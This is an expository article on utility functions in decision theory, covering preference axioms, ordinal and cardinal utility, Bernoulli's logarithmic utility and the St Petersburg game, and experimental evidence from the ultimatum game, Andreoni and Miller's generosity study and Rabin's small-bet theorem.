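# What a utility function is, and how it differs from money and pleasure

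## What a utility function is

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, giving the higher number to whichever outcome an agent prefers. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. If someone would rather have tea than coffee, a utility function for that person gives tea the larger number. Utility functions are the central tool of decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind agents' choices. Economists use them to describe what consumers buy, and philosophers use them to say what makes a choice rational when the outcome is uncertain.

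The word "utility" is older than this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes an earlier period in economics when most writers thought people sought pleasure, and "utility" meant the amount of pleasure a thing would bring. Outside economics, people often treat money as utility because it is easy to count. Both uses survive, which makes it hard to know which meaning an objection to "utility" is aimed at. Someone who points out that people care about more than money, or more than pleasure, may have refuted only a popular substitute for the formal concept.

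### Preferences and outcomes

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. It differs from the claim that one option is better, which isn't about any particular agent, and from simply liking something, which doesn't require a comparison. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is a disposition to choose or a state of mind behind the choice, but the definitions below work on either view.

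The agent ranks outcomes. An outcome is whatever a choice may lead to, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. The Stanford entry on preferences gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference will depend on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so "wood" and "bricks" don't fully describe what she is choosing between.

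Suppose Mara has three job offers. Job A pays the most, job B is the most enjoyable, and job C is in the town where her ill father lives.

| Job | Pay | Enjoyment (out of 10) | Near her father |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 5 | no |
| B | 60,000 | 8 | no |
| C | 50,000 | 6 | yes |

Mara ranks C first, B second and A last. Ranking the jobs by pay gives A, B, C, the reverse of her order. Ranking them by enjoyment gives B, C, A, which correctly puts A last but swaps B and C. So neither pay nor enjoyment is a utility function for Mara. But we can easily write one by assigning 1 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C.

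In general, write X ≽ Y for "the agent finds X at least as good as Y". The agent strictly prefers X when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent when both hold. A function u represents the agent's preferences when, for every pair of outcomes X and Y,

u(X) ≥ u(Y) if and only if X ≽ Y.

Whether such a function exists depends on two properties of the agent's preferences, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.

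A utility function needs both completeness and transitivity. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so preferences represented by numbers must be complete. They must also be transitive. If Mara preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be larger than u(B), u(B) larger than u(C), and u(C) larger than u(A), which is impossible. When the set of outcomes is finite, completeness and transitivity are also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states this as a theorem. A quick proof assigns each outcome the number of outcomes in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If job C is better than job B, and job B is better than job A, they get 3, 2 and 1. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything Y is at least as good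 as, so X's number cannot be lower. If X is strictly better, X's count includes X but Y's does not, so X's number is higher.

Both properties are disputed as standards of rationality. A person may have no idea whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and it is hard to say what mistake she is making. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

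A better-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The dealer can repeat this for as long as she has money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument assumes each swap is always worth some sum to her, however small, whatever she has already paid. That assumption seems fairly mild for stamps but would be stronger for friends or careers.

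### The preferences come first

Under this definition, Mara first ranks the jobs, for whatever reasons she has, and a theorist then picks numbers that match her ranking. "C has more utility for Mara" therefore only means that she prefers C, so it can't explain why she prefers it. She prefers C because her father is ill, and she would rather be near him than earn another 10,000 a year at work she would like more.

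The sentence was once a real explanation that could be true or false. When utility meant pleasure, it meant that people preferred X to Y because X would please them more. At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, social scientists should limit themselves to comparisons of more and less. Preference then became the basic notion, and later theorists built their utility functions to reflect it. They kept the word "utility", which is probably why the sentence still sounds like an explanation even though it is now circular.

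Some philosophers want utility to explain choices, and hold that the numbers measure how strongly the agent desires each outcome. That claim goes beyond the definition of a utility function and needs its own defence.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent Mara's ranking, and so do −40, 0 and 1,000,000. When only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any change that keeps the order gives an equally good utility function. Pareto and his followers, the ordinalists, thought utility was only ordinal. They reasoned that choices can show that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but not that tea has twice the utility of coffee.

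This created a serious problem for the theory of risky choice. The standard rule, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But if the numbers are arbitrary apart from their order, the option with the highest average may depend on which numbers the theorist chose.

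Frank Ramsey recognized in 1926 that choices between gambles reveal more than choices between certain outcomes, which reveal only an order of preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea in a simpler form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Here is how their method applies to Mara.

If she prefers outcome C to outcome A, we can start by giving them any two numbers that rank C higher, such as u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. The choice of numbers is a convention.

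Now we let her choose between B for certain and a lottery, which is a gamble with known probabilities. This lottery gives her either C or A. Suppose she prefers B when the chance of C is 50% but takes the lottery when it is 90%, so she switches somewhere in between. By adjusting the odds, we find that she is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A.

If she also values a lottery at its expected utility, the lottery is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She finds B exactly as good, so u(B) = 0.7.

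The same method works for outcomes better or worse than the two starting points. If Mara is offered a dream job D, and she is indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of D or A, then half of u(D) must equal 1, so u(D) is 2. A dreadful job E gets a negative number. If she is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of E, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(E) must equal 0, so u(E) is −4.

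These numbers carry more information than the order of the jobs. Squaring the numbers for the three original jobs leaves A at 0 and C at 1 but lowers B from 0.7 to 0.49. The order is unchanged, so the squares work equally well as ordinal utilities. But they give a different result when Mara chooses between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A. The lottery is worth 0.6 on either set of numbers. B is worth 0.7 on the original numbers, so she would keep B, but only 0.49 on the squared numbers, so she would gamble. We already know that she won't give up B for less than a 70% chance of C, so the squared numbers misrepresent her preferences.

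Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor, and adding or subtracting the same amount from each, never alters a choice because it affects every average in the same way. If every number is multiplied by 10 and then increased by 5, the jobs get 5, 12 and 15. The lottery now averages 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, which is still less than B's 12, so she keeps B.

A utility scale works like a temperature scale, a comparison that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses. To make a thermometer, someone marks the mercury's level as 0 when water freezes and 100 when it boils, then reads every other temperature as a fraction of the distance between the marks. Job A is Mara's freezing point, job C is her boiling point, and job B sits 70% of the way up. The comparison also shows which statements make sense. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as a day at 10 on that scale,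 but not in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and the matching step from 68 to 104 Fahrenheit is twice the step from 50 to 68.

Utility of this kind is cardinal, which means that ratios of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are conventional. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale. On every permissible set of numbers for Mara, the step from A to B is 7/3 the size of the step from B to C. But there is no fact about whether C has twice the utility of B, or whether A has any utility at all. Length is different because only its unit is conventional, so one pencil can be twice as long as another.

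The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Suppose a friend of Mara's ranks the three jobs as she does and gives the same answer about the 70% lottery. If the theorist chooses the same zero and unit for both of them, they have the same utility function. Yet job C might be wonderful for one and the least bad of three miserable options for the other.

### The axioms and the theorem

The method seems suspicious because it assumes that Mara maximises expected utility, which the ordinalists had said made no sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good answer by comparing utility to temperature. We can't observe temperature directly either, so we measure it through its effects, and for that we have to assume something about how the effects depend on it. Decision theorists ordinarily use the rule of maximising expected utility to work out the best choice from an agent's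 utilities. This method uses the same rule to infer the utilities from the agent's choices.

The assumption is testable, because Mara's preferences could contradict it. With u(B) set at 0.7, a coin toss between B and C has an expected utility of 0.85, so she should be indifferent between that coin toss and an 85% chance of C with a 15% chance of A. If she clearly prefers one, then no assignment of numbers to the jobs makes her a maximiser of expected utility. The method works for preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, a list of conditions given by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain.

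The third is continuity. If Mara ranks C over B over A, there is some probability at which a lottery between C and A is exactly as good to her as B. This means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the chance. Some people find this implausible because, they say, no probability of winning ten dollars could make them accept a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

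The fourth axiom is independence. If Mara finds one option at least as good as another, she should also find a lottery containing the first at least as good as an otherwise identical lottery containing the second. Suppose a coin flip decides her job. Tails gives her job A, and heads gives her B or C, whichever she chose in advance. Since she prefers C to B, she should choose C. The chance of getting A on tails gives her no reason to switch, because her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then she does not get A. Independence is the most contested of the axioms, and many people's actual choices violate it.

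Another condition, reduction, requires an agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities, even if one takes two draws and the other takes one. Some presentations list reduction as a fifth axiom, and others treat it as a technical assumption.

The theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. It states that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second exactly when the first's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, which means that any other function u′ meeting this condition has the form u′ = a·u + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. Results like this, which show that preferences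 meeting certain conditions can be described numerically in a certain way, are called representation theorems.

Mara's case shows roughly why it is true. Consider a lottery with a 50% chance of B, a 20% chance of C and a 30% chance of A. By continuity, she finds some mixture of C and A exactly as good as B, in her case a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A. By independence, replacing B with that mixture makes the lottery neither better nor worse for her. By reduction, only the overall probabilities then matter, which are 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55 for C and the remaining 0.45 for A. Every lottery over the three jobs can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best job and otherwise the worst, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

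Mara need not calculate anything, or even have heard of a utility function. The theorem guarantees only that if her preferences meet its conditions, she will choose as if she had calculated with u.

Many authors also use the theorem to argue that people ought to maximise expected utility. They reason that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and that the theorem supplies a function u for such preferences, so a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets it out, the argument also needs the premise that u is the agent's true utility function. That premise is harmless if "utility" just means whatever the method produces. But a reader who takes utility to be pleasure, strength of desire, or how well a life is going has no reason yet to think that u measures any of those.

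### Preferences that no utility function represents

The theorem about order assumed that the set of outcomes was finite. Without that assumption, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function exists. The standard counterexample comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, who in 1954 investigated when a numerical function can represent a preference ordering. It is the lexicographic ordering of the points of a plane, which ranks points as a dictionary ranks words, by the first coordinate and then by the second if the first is tied. Suppes (1955) mentions this example in *Decision Processes*, a review of the volume that contained Debreu's article.

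A man might rank jobs by how many hours a week they let him spend with his father, and look at pay only to break ties. His preferences are complete, since any two different jobs differ in hours or pay, and they are also transitive. But if hours and pay can take any value on a continuous scale, no utility function can represent his preferences.

To see why, suppose he had one. For each number of hours, compare the job that pays 50,000 with the job that pays 60,000. He prefers the better-paid one, so there is a gap between their utilities. The gaps for different numbers of hours cannot overlap, because he prefers any job with more hours to any job with fewer, whatever they pay. Every gap contains a fraction, so each number of hours would have a fraction of its own. But the points on a continuous scale are uncountable, which means that no list, even an infinite one, can include them all. The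 fractions can all be listed, so there are too few of them for each number of hours to have its own, and the utility function cannot exist.

The argument requires uncountably many options. If hours came in whole minutes and pay in whole cents, the man would have a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gets this wrong when it cites Debreu for the claim that a utility function may fail to exist even for a finite set of alternatives. The counting argument given earlier for Mara's jobs refutes that claim. The same entry later makes the opposite error, stating that a utility function can represent all complete and transitive preferences. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks were confused on this point, and named Fama and Miller's as one that treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient.

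The man with the ill father is not necessarily irrational, but his preferences are not continuous. The smallest loss of time with his father outweighs any gain in pay, so a single number for each job cannot represent his preferences. Two numbers can, if jobs are compared first by time with his father and by pay only when those times are equal. In the same 1954 volume, Melvin Hausner dropped the corresponding axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and found that ordered lists of numbers could replace single numbers.

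### What the axioms leave open

None of these conditions refers to pay, enjoyment, fathers, or anything else that a person might care about. Completeness requires an agent to rank the outcomes somehow, and the others restrict how some of those rankings fit with the rest. Someone who knew the three jobs only as A, B and C could still check every axiom. Peter Fishburn remarked in a survey of the field that most utility theories, without their interpretation, amount to abstract mathematical theories of binary relations.

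The axioms don't require an agent to care about anything in particular. Someone who ranked Mara's three jobs by pay alone could satisfy the axioms, and so could someone who ranked them by enjoyment alone, or who always wanted the job with the longest commute. Each would have a utility function that is formally as good as Mara's.

This independence from psychology was part of the modern concept's appeal from early on. In *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* (1892), Fisher observed that economists could use his definition of utility without taking a view on the laws of pleasure and pain, or on whether duty can move people independently of pleasure. He did not think those questions were meaningless or unimportant.

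## Money as the measure of value

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't specify what an agent cares about, and many people who apply them measure value in money, for good reasons. Two people who count the same pile of coins will get the same total, while nobody knows how to count pleasure that way. Money divides finely enough for a theorist to ask whether someone would pay 100 for a lottery ticket, and then whether she would pay 101. People can also usually exchange money for other things they want, such as better food or a shorter working week.

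Some agents aim almost entirely at money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a company's directors who want to know how to promote shareholder value. The utility function they need comes from that goal and doesn't have to match what any one director wants. Governments also measure value in money when they use cost-benefit analysis. To decide whether to build a bridge, analysts add up what some people would pay to have it, subtract what others would want in compensation, and compare the result with the cost of construction. This puts very different benefits on one scale, but it counts a gain of 100 pounds the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one.

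Money also works well as a measure for small bets. If someone with 10,000 in savings chooses between wagers of a few coins, no result will noticeably change how rich she is, so she can usually pick the wager that pays more on average. Bernoulli accepted this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of his 1738 Latin paper, but objected to using money as the measure for larger sums.

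### The St Petersburg game

Before Daniel Bernoulli, mathematicians valued a gamble at its expected payoff, the average of the possible prizes weighted by their probabilities. His cousin Nicolas had posed a problem for which this rule gives an absurd answer. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The game is now named after the academy in St Petersburg that published Bernoulli's answer.

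The chance that the game ends on the first toss is 1/2, on the second 1/4, on the third 1/8. The expected payoff is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …,

which is infinite. By the usual rule, Paul should refuse to sell his place in the game at any price. Nicolas Bernoulli thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell it for 20 ducats. It is easy to see why, since Paul wins more than 20 ducats only if the first five tosses are all tails, which happens one time in 32.

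Bernoulli concluded that the rule averaged the wrong quantity. A thing's price is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, yet the poor man seems wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man seems wise to buy it at that price. If both are right, the prizes and odds alone don't determine what the ticket is worth to each man.

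### Bernoulli's logarithm

Bernoulli proposed that a very small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. An extra ducat then means as much to someone with 100 ducats as ten extra ducats mean to someone with 1,000. In symbols, if w is wealth and b is a constant,

du = b · dw/w, and so u(w) = b · log w, plus an arbitrary constant.

Logarithmic utility is the best-known version of the idea that money has diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. Doubling a person's wealth always adds the same amount of utility, and halving it always subtracts that amount.

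Suppose a woman has $10,000 and someone offers her a coin toss that gains her $10,000 on heads and loses her $5,000 on tails. On average the bet gains her $2,500, so if she cared only about expected payoff, she would take it. But if her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she is indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it. Heads doubles her wealth and tails halves it, so the possible gain in utility equals the possible loss, and the two are equally likely.

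For an even bet of this kind, the certain wealth that she would find exactly as good as the bet is the square root of the product of the two possible levels of final wealth. Here that is √(20,000 × 5,000) = 10,000, which is what she already has. If she had 100,000, the same bet would be as good as having about 102,225, so she should accept. If she had only 6,000, it would be as good as having 4,000, and she ought to pay up to 2,000 to get out of it.

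Applied to the St Petersburg game, the logarithm gives Bernoulli these values for Paul's place:

| Paul's other wealth (ducats) | Value of the game to him (ducats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | about 6 |

The game's value to Paul is finite as long as his wealth is, and he would need a very large fortune before it made sense to pay 20 ducats to play.

The theory also explained why a merchant and an insurer can both gain from the same contract, which expected payoff could not. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant has goods on a ship from Amsterdam that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they reach St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800 to insure them. Judged by expected payoff, he should never buy the policy. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if his other wealth is below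 about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 can sensibly offer it. For small bets, logarithmic utility gives nearly the same answer as expected payoff. For someone with 10,000 rubles, taking a fair coin toss for 10 rubles is only as bad as losing about 0.005 rubles.

The logarithm is less well supported than the general idea. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had reached a similar solution in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes. Cramer first supposed that all sums above about 17 million ducats were equally good, which made the game worth 13 ducats. He then supposed that utility grows as the square root of money, which made it worth about 2.9. All three curves give the game a finite value, so we can't tell from people's reluctance to pay for the game which is correct.

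The logarithm does not solve the problem for every game, either. Suppose Peter's prizes leave Paul with a total wealth of 2 ducats, then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, squaring the total with each further toss. Each step doubles the logarithm while halving the probability, so the expected utility is again infinite if Peter can pay every prize, which is doubtful. Only a utility function with an upper limit, like Cramer's first proposal, rules out all such games. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that philosophers are divided over whether utility has a limit. The theorem described earlier is unaffected, because it covers only lotteries over a finite set of outcomes.

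### A function of money, or money itself

Bernoulli refuted the claim that utility is proportional to money, but he still treated utility as a function of money alone. On his view, a theorist who knew how much a person owned could calculate the utility of any further gain. The two positions are easy to confuse because both make utility depend only on wealth, but Bernoulli's allows the graph of utility against wealth to have any shape, not just a straight line.

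Bernoulli knew of exceptions to the rule that a given sum is worth more to a poorer man than to a richer one. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli called such cases exceedingly rare and set them aside. He also defined wealth broadly to include anything that can satisfy a want, such as a beggar's ability to beg. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year would probably not give up begging for fifty, so by Bernoulli's definition his wealth is more than fifty ducats, even if he has no money.

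Taking the logarithm or square root of pay doesn't give a utility function that fits Mara's preferences, because it still puts the best-paid job first, and she ranked it last. When two offers differ only in pay, her utility may still rise with pay, perhaps more slowly as pay gets higher. So money can have diminishing marginal utility for her even though it isn't what she maximises.

Economists use the same kind of curve to model risk aversion, the preference for a guaranteed sum over a gamble with a higher expected payoff. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rightly calls this odd. A person could love risk even though each extra pound means less to her than the last, or hate it even though she values every pound equally. Bernoulli assumed what money was worth to people and derived their attitude to gambles from that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method instead derives the curve from the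 gambles a person accepts, so it takes a further argument to show that her thousandth pound matters less to her than her first.

### Turning money down

The most familiar evidence that people don't maximise money comes from the ultimatum game. Two strangers have a sum to divide, say 10 dollars. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split. If the other, the responder, accepts it, they divide the money that way, and if she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

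Werner Güth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 1982 and found that proposers typically offered much more than the minimum, and that some responders turned down positive sums. Joseph Henrich and colleagues later ran it in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where behaviour differed a great deal. Responders in some societies accepted almost anything, while those in others refused even generous offers, but no society's results as a whole matched the prediction for people who want only money.

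This is strong evidence against money as a universal proxy, but much weaker evidence against utility theory. A responder who rejects 2 dollars when the proposer would keep 8 shows that she prefers nothing for both of them to that split, and a utility function can easily represent that preference. Suppose her utility is her own payoff minus half the amount by which the other player's payoff exceeds it. The split then has a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and rejecting it has a utility of 0. She would accept an offer of 4, since 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

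*Preferences for Altruism*, a set of lecture notes by the economist James Andreoni, lists several models of fairness that can produce rejections. Some, like the function above, include a dislike of unequal payoffs. In another, people return kindness for kindness, so the responder cares about how the proposer treated her as well as about the amounts. If that is her reason, "2 dollars for me and 8 for him" is too short a description of the outcome, just as "wood" and "bricks" were.

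A single choice can't conflict with utility theory, because some ranking always puts the chosen option first. Testing the theory requires several choices by the same person, arranged so that they could be inconsistent with one another.

### Is generosity consistent?

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) designed such a test. They recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses and asked each of them to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. Most subjects faced eight of these problems, and the last group faced eleven. In one problem, the subject had 75 tokens, each worth 2 points if she kept it and 1 point if she passed it on. In another, she again had 75 tokens, but each was worth 1 point if she kept it and 2 if she passed it on. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each subject's decisions at random and paid it out at 10 cents a point.

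Andreoni and Miller changed the values to vary how many points a subject had to give up for her partner to gain one. She gave up 2 points in the first of those two problems and half a point in the second. This let them treat "points for me" and "points for the other person" as two goods and ask whether people chose between them as consistently as economic theory requires of a shopper.

The standard of consistency was GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses A when she could have afforded B, her choice reveals that she finds A at least as good as B. If she also chooses B when she could have afforded C, her choices indirectly reveal that she finds A at least as good as C, and such a chain can be any length. Her choices violate GARP if a chain runs from A to B and she chose B when she could have bought A with money left over. She would then have passed up a cheaper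 option that her own choices reveal to be at least as good.

A subject could violate GARP in just the two 75-token problems. Suppose that when tokens are worth more to her, she holds 10 and passes 65, which gives her 20 points and her partner 65. When they are worth more to her partner, she holds 65 and passes 10, which gives her 65 points and her partner 20. In each problem, she could have had the division she chose in the other for 52.5 tokens, with 22.5 left over. Her first choice therefore reveals that she prefers 20 points for herself and 65 for her partner to the reverse, and her second reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both payoffs could lead to both choices, whether she is selfish or generous.

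Conversely, if a person's choices from ordinary budgets like these satisfy GARP, she could have made them by maximizing some well-behaved utility function.

Of the 176 subjects, 158 had no violations. For most of the other 18, an arbitrarily small change would have removed the violations. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious each case was by the fraction to which the subject's budgets would have to shrink for the violations to disappear, and set a threshold of 0.95. Only three subjects fell below it, the lowest at 0.83. Andreoni and Miller concluded that over 98% of the subjects made choices consistent with utility maximisation.

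Subjects were unlikely to satisfy the axioms by chance. In a simulation of 50,000 subjects who chose at random, 78.1% violated the axioms on the eight problems, and 94.7% did so with eleven problems. The real subjects violated them far less often.

Andreoni and Miller then looked for utility functions that could explain the subjects' choices. Three simple functions exactly fitted the choices of 43% of the subjects, and they assigned everyone else to the function that came closest. Let s be the subject's own payoff and o the other person's.

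| What the subject maximised | Utility function | Exact fit | Closest fit | Share of all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | s | 40 | 43 | 47.2% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | min(s, o) | 25 | 28.5 | 30.4% |
| The sum of the payoffs | s + o | 11 | 28.5 | 22.4% |

(The halves appear because one subject was equally close to two functions.)

The 40 people in the first row were the only ones who behaved as pure money-maximisers. The 25 in the second always divided the points equally, whatever that cost, and the 11 in the third gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. For the people who fitted less exactly, Andreoni and Miller estimated functions of the form

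U = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on one's own payoff and ρ reflects how readily a person shifts points between herself and the other as the price of giving changes. The estimates of a were 0.758 for the nearly selfish group, 0.654 for the near-equal dividers and 0.576 for those who came close to maximising the sum. These functions also did reasonably well outside the experiment. In an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated, about 20% of choices were cooperative. The fitted functions implied a figure between 6.25% and 22.4%.

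Eckel (2021), in a review also titled *Giving according to GARP*, describes the main result as showing that transfers respond to prices and endowments much as purchases do. If anything, the subjects were more consistent than some shoppers. Andreoni and Miller mention a study by Reinhard Sippel, with eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, in which 95% of subjects violated GARP. The comparison shows that consistency is an empirical question and that people can fail the test. It doesn't show that altruism is especially orderly, because a test with more goods gives people more ways to violate GARP.

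The generosity test also had a gap. Its budgets never let a subject destroy money, as a responder does when she rejects an offer. Andreoni and Miller partly filled this gap by giving the last group of 34 subjects five extra problems. In one, the subject got 10 points and her partner got 130, and she chose how much each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. At 10 cents, she would get $1 and her partner $13. At 6 cents, she would get $0.60 and her partner $7.80. Eight of the 34 reduced at least one of the payouts, mostly when the partner was ahead. Four of the eight made choices that still fitted a utility function of the usual convex shape, allowing for jealousy, and four did not. These numbers are small, but the four whose choices did not fit are better evidence against utility theory than any number of people who simply give up money.

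### Rabin's theorem

People also turn down money in a way that is much harder to explain by what they care about. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem about small bets, such as a coin toss in which a person loses 10 dollars or gains 11. Many people would decline this bet, and that seems harmless. But suppose a woman would decline it however rich or poor she was, never values an extra dollar more as she gets richer, and maximises the expected utility of her total wealth. Then she must also decline any 50–50 bet on which she could lose 100 dollars, no matter how much she could win.

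The proof uses only arithmetic. Let the last 10 dollars she owns be worth 1 unit of utility. Since she declines the bet, the next 11 dollars are worth at most 1 unit to her. She would also decline if she were 11 dollars richer, so the 11 dollars after that are worth no more to her than the 10 she would then be risking. Those 10 are the last of the 11 she gained, and later dollars are worth no more than earlier ones, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit. By the same reasoning, the next 11 dollars are worth at most (10/11)² of a unit, and so on. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 11 units to her.

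Losses grow as she goes down. The last 10 dollars are worth 1 unit and the 10 before them at least as much, so losing 20 costs at least 2 units. At each lower level of wealth she still declines the bet, which means that losing another 10 dollars would cost her at least as much as regaining 11 would be worth. Those 11 dollars consist of the 10 she lost most recently and 1 from the 10 before that. It follows that each further 20 dollars costs at least 1.1 times as much as the previous 20. For a loss of 100, the total is at least

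2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.662 + 2.928 = 12.21 units.

Since no prize can make up for that, she would decline a coin toss between losing 100 dollars and winning a billion.

Small bets hardly change her wealth, so her utility function must curve very sharply for her to decline them. Under Rabin's assumptions, the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one-eleventh with every 21 dollars she gains. By the time she was 2,100 dollars richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. Bernoulli's logarithmic function curves far too gently for this. Someone with logarithmic utility declines the bet only if her total wealth is less than 110 dollars.

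In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) offered the bet in euros to 77 students in Rotterdam, and 88% declined. Testing whether a person would decline at every level of wealth is harder, because researchers can't make a student rich. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that if most people decline, including people richer than a given student, then she would probably decline too if she had their money. They also describe an experiment that James Cox and colleagues published in 2013. German students, who had a small chance of playing for real money through a casino, chose between a certain sum and a coin toss that would leave them with either 110 euros more than that sum or 100 less. The certain sums ran from 3,000 to 110,000 euros, and most students preferred the certain sum at all six levels tested.

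### Final wealth, or gains and losses

The standard reply is that Rabin's argument applies only to versions of expected utility theory in which the prizes are amounts of final wealth. Cox and Sadiraj point out in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that the theory's axioms don't specify what the prizes are. They could be final wealth, as Rabin assumed, or gains and losses. Ariel Rubinstein makes the same criticism in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, noting that Rabin's argument relies on the implicit assumption of final wealth.

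The assumption matters because the proof uses the woman's refusal again at each level of wealth. If her utility function applies to gains and losses, each refusal is the same comparison between losing 10 and gaining 11, whatever her wealth. Repeating it at other levels gives no new information about her, so the proof cannot construct its chain of inequalities.

Cox and Sadiraj describe a utility function that subtracts 0.9 for each dollar lost and adds roughly y^0.9 for a gain of y dollars. Someone with this function needs a possible gain of about $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so she declines an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. She needs about $3,411 to risk $1,680, which is cautious but not absurd. If she instead maximised the expected utility of her final wealth, declining the $100 bet at every level of wealth would commit her to declining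 any even bet with a possible loss of $1,680, however large the possible gain.

The reply works, but it gives up the final-wealth assumption, which economists had relied on for fifty years, as Safra and Segal (2006) note in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*. They also show that many rival theories that keep the assumption run into similar trouble. Without it, a person's choice can depend on the point from which she measures gains and losses. Suppose a woman with Cox and Sadiraj's function has 5,000 dollars and can either leave things as they are or toss a coin to lose 100 or win 120. She declines, because she would need a prize of 149. Now suppose she has just handed over 100 dollars and can either take 100 for certain or toss a coin for 220 or nothing. She tosses the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of about 64.2 and the certain 100 has a utility of about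 63.1. In both versions she chooses between ending up with 5,000 for certain and an even chance of 4,900 or 5,120.

Bleichrodt and colleagues found some evidence of this in their students. In one question, students would receive 11 euros and choose between keeping it and taking a bet that would lose 10 or gain 11. In another, they would receive 1 euro and choose between a certain 10 more and a bet that paid 21 or nothing. The possible totals were identical, and the odds were close to even. When the bet included a loss, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% when it did not. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and most students were cautious both times, so the starting point explains only part of their caution. The students came from a single university, and most were studying finance.

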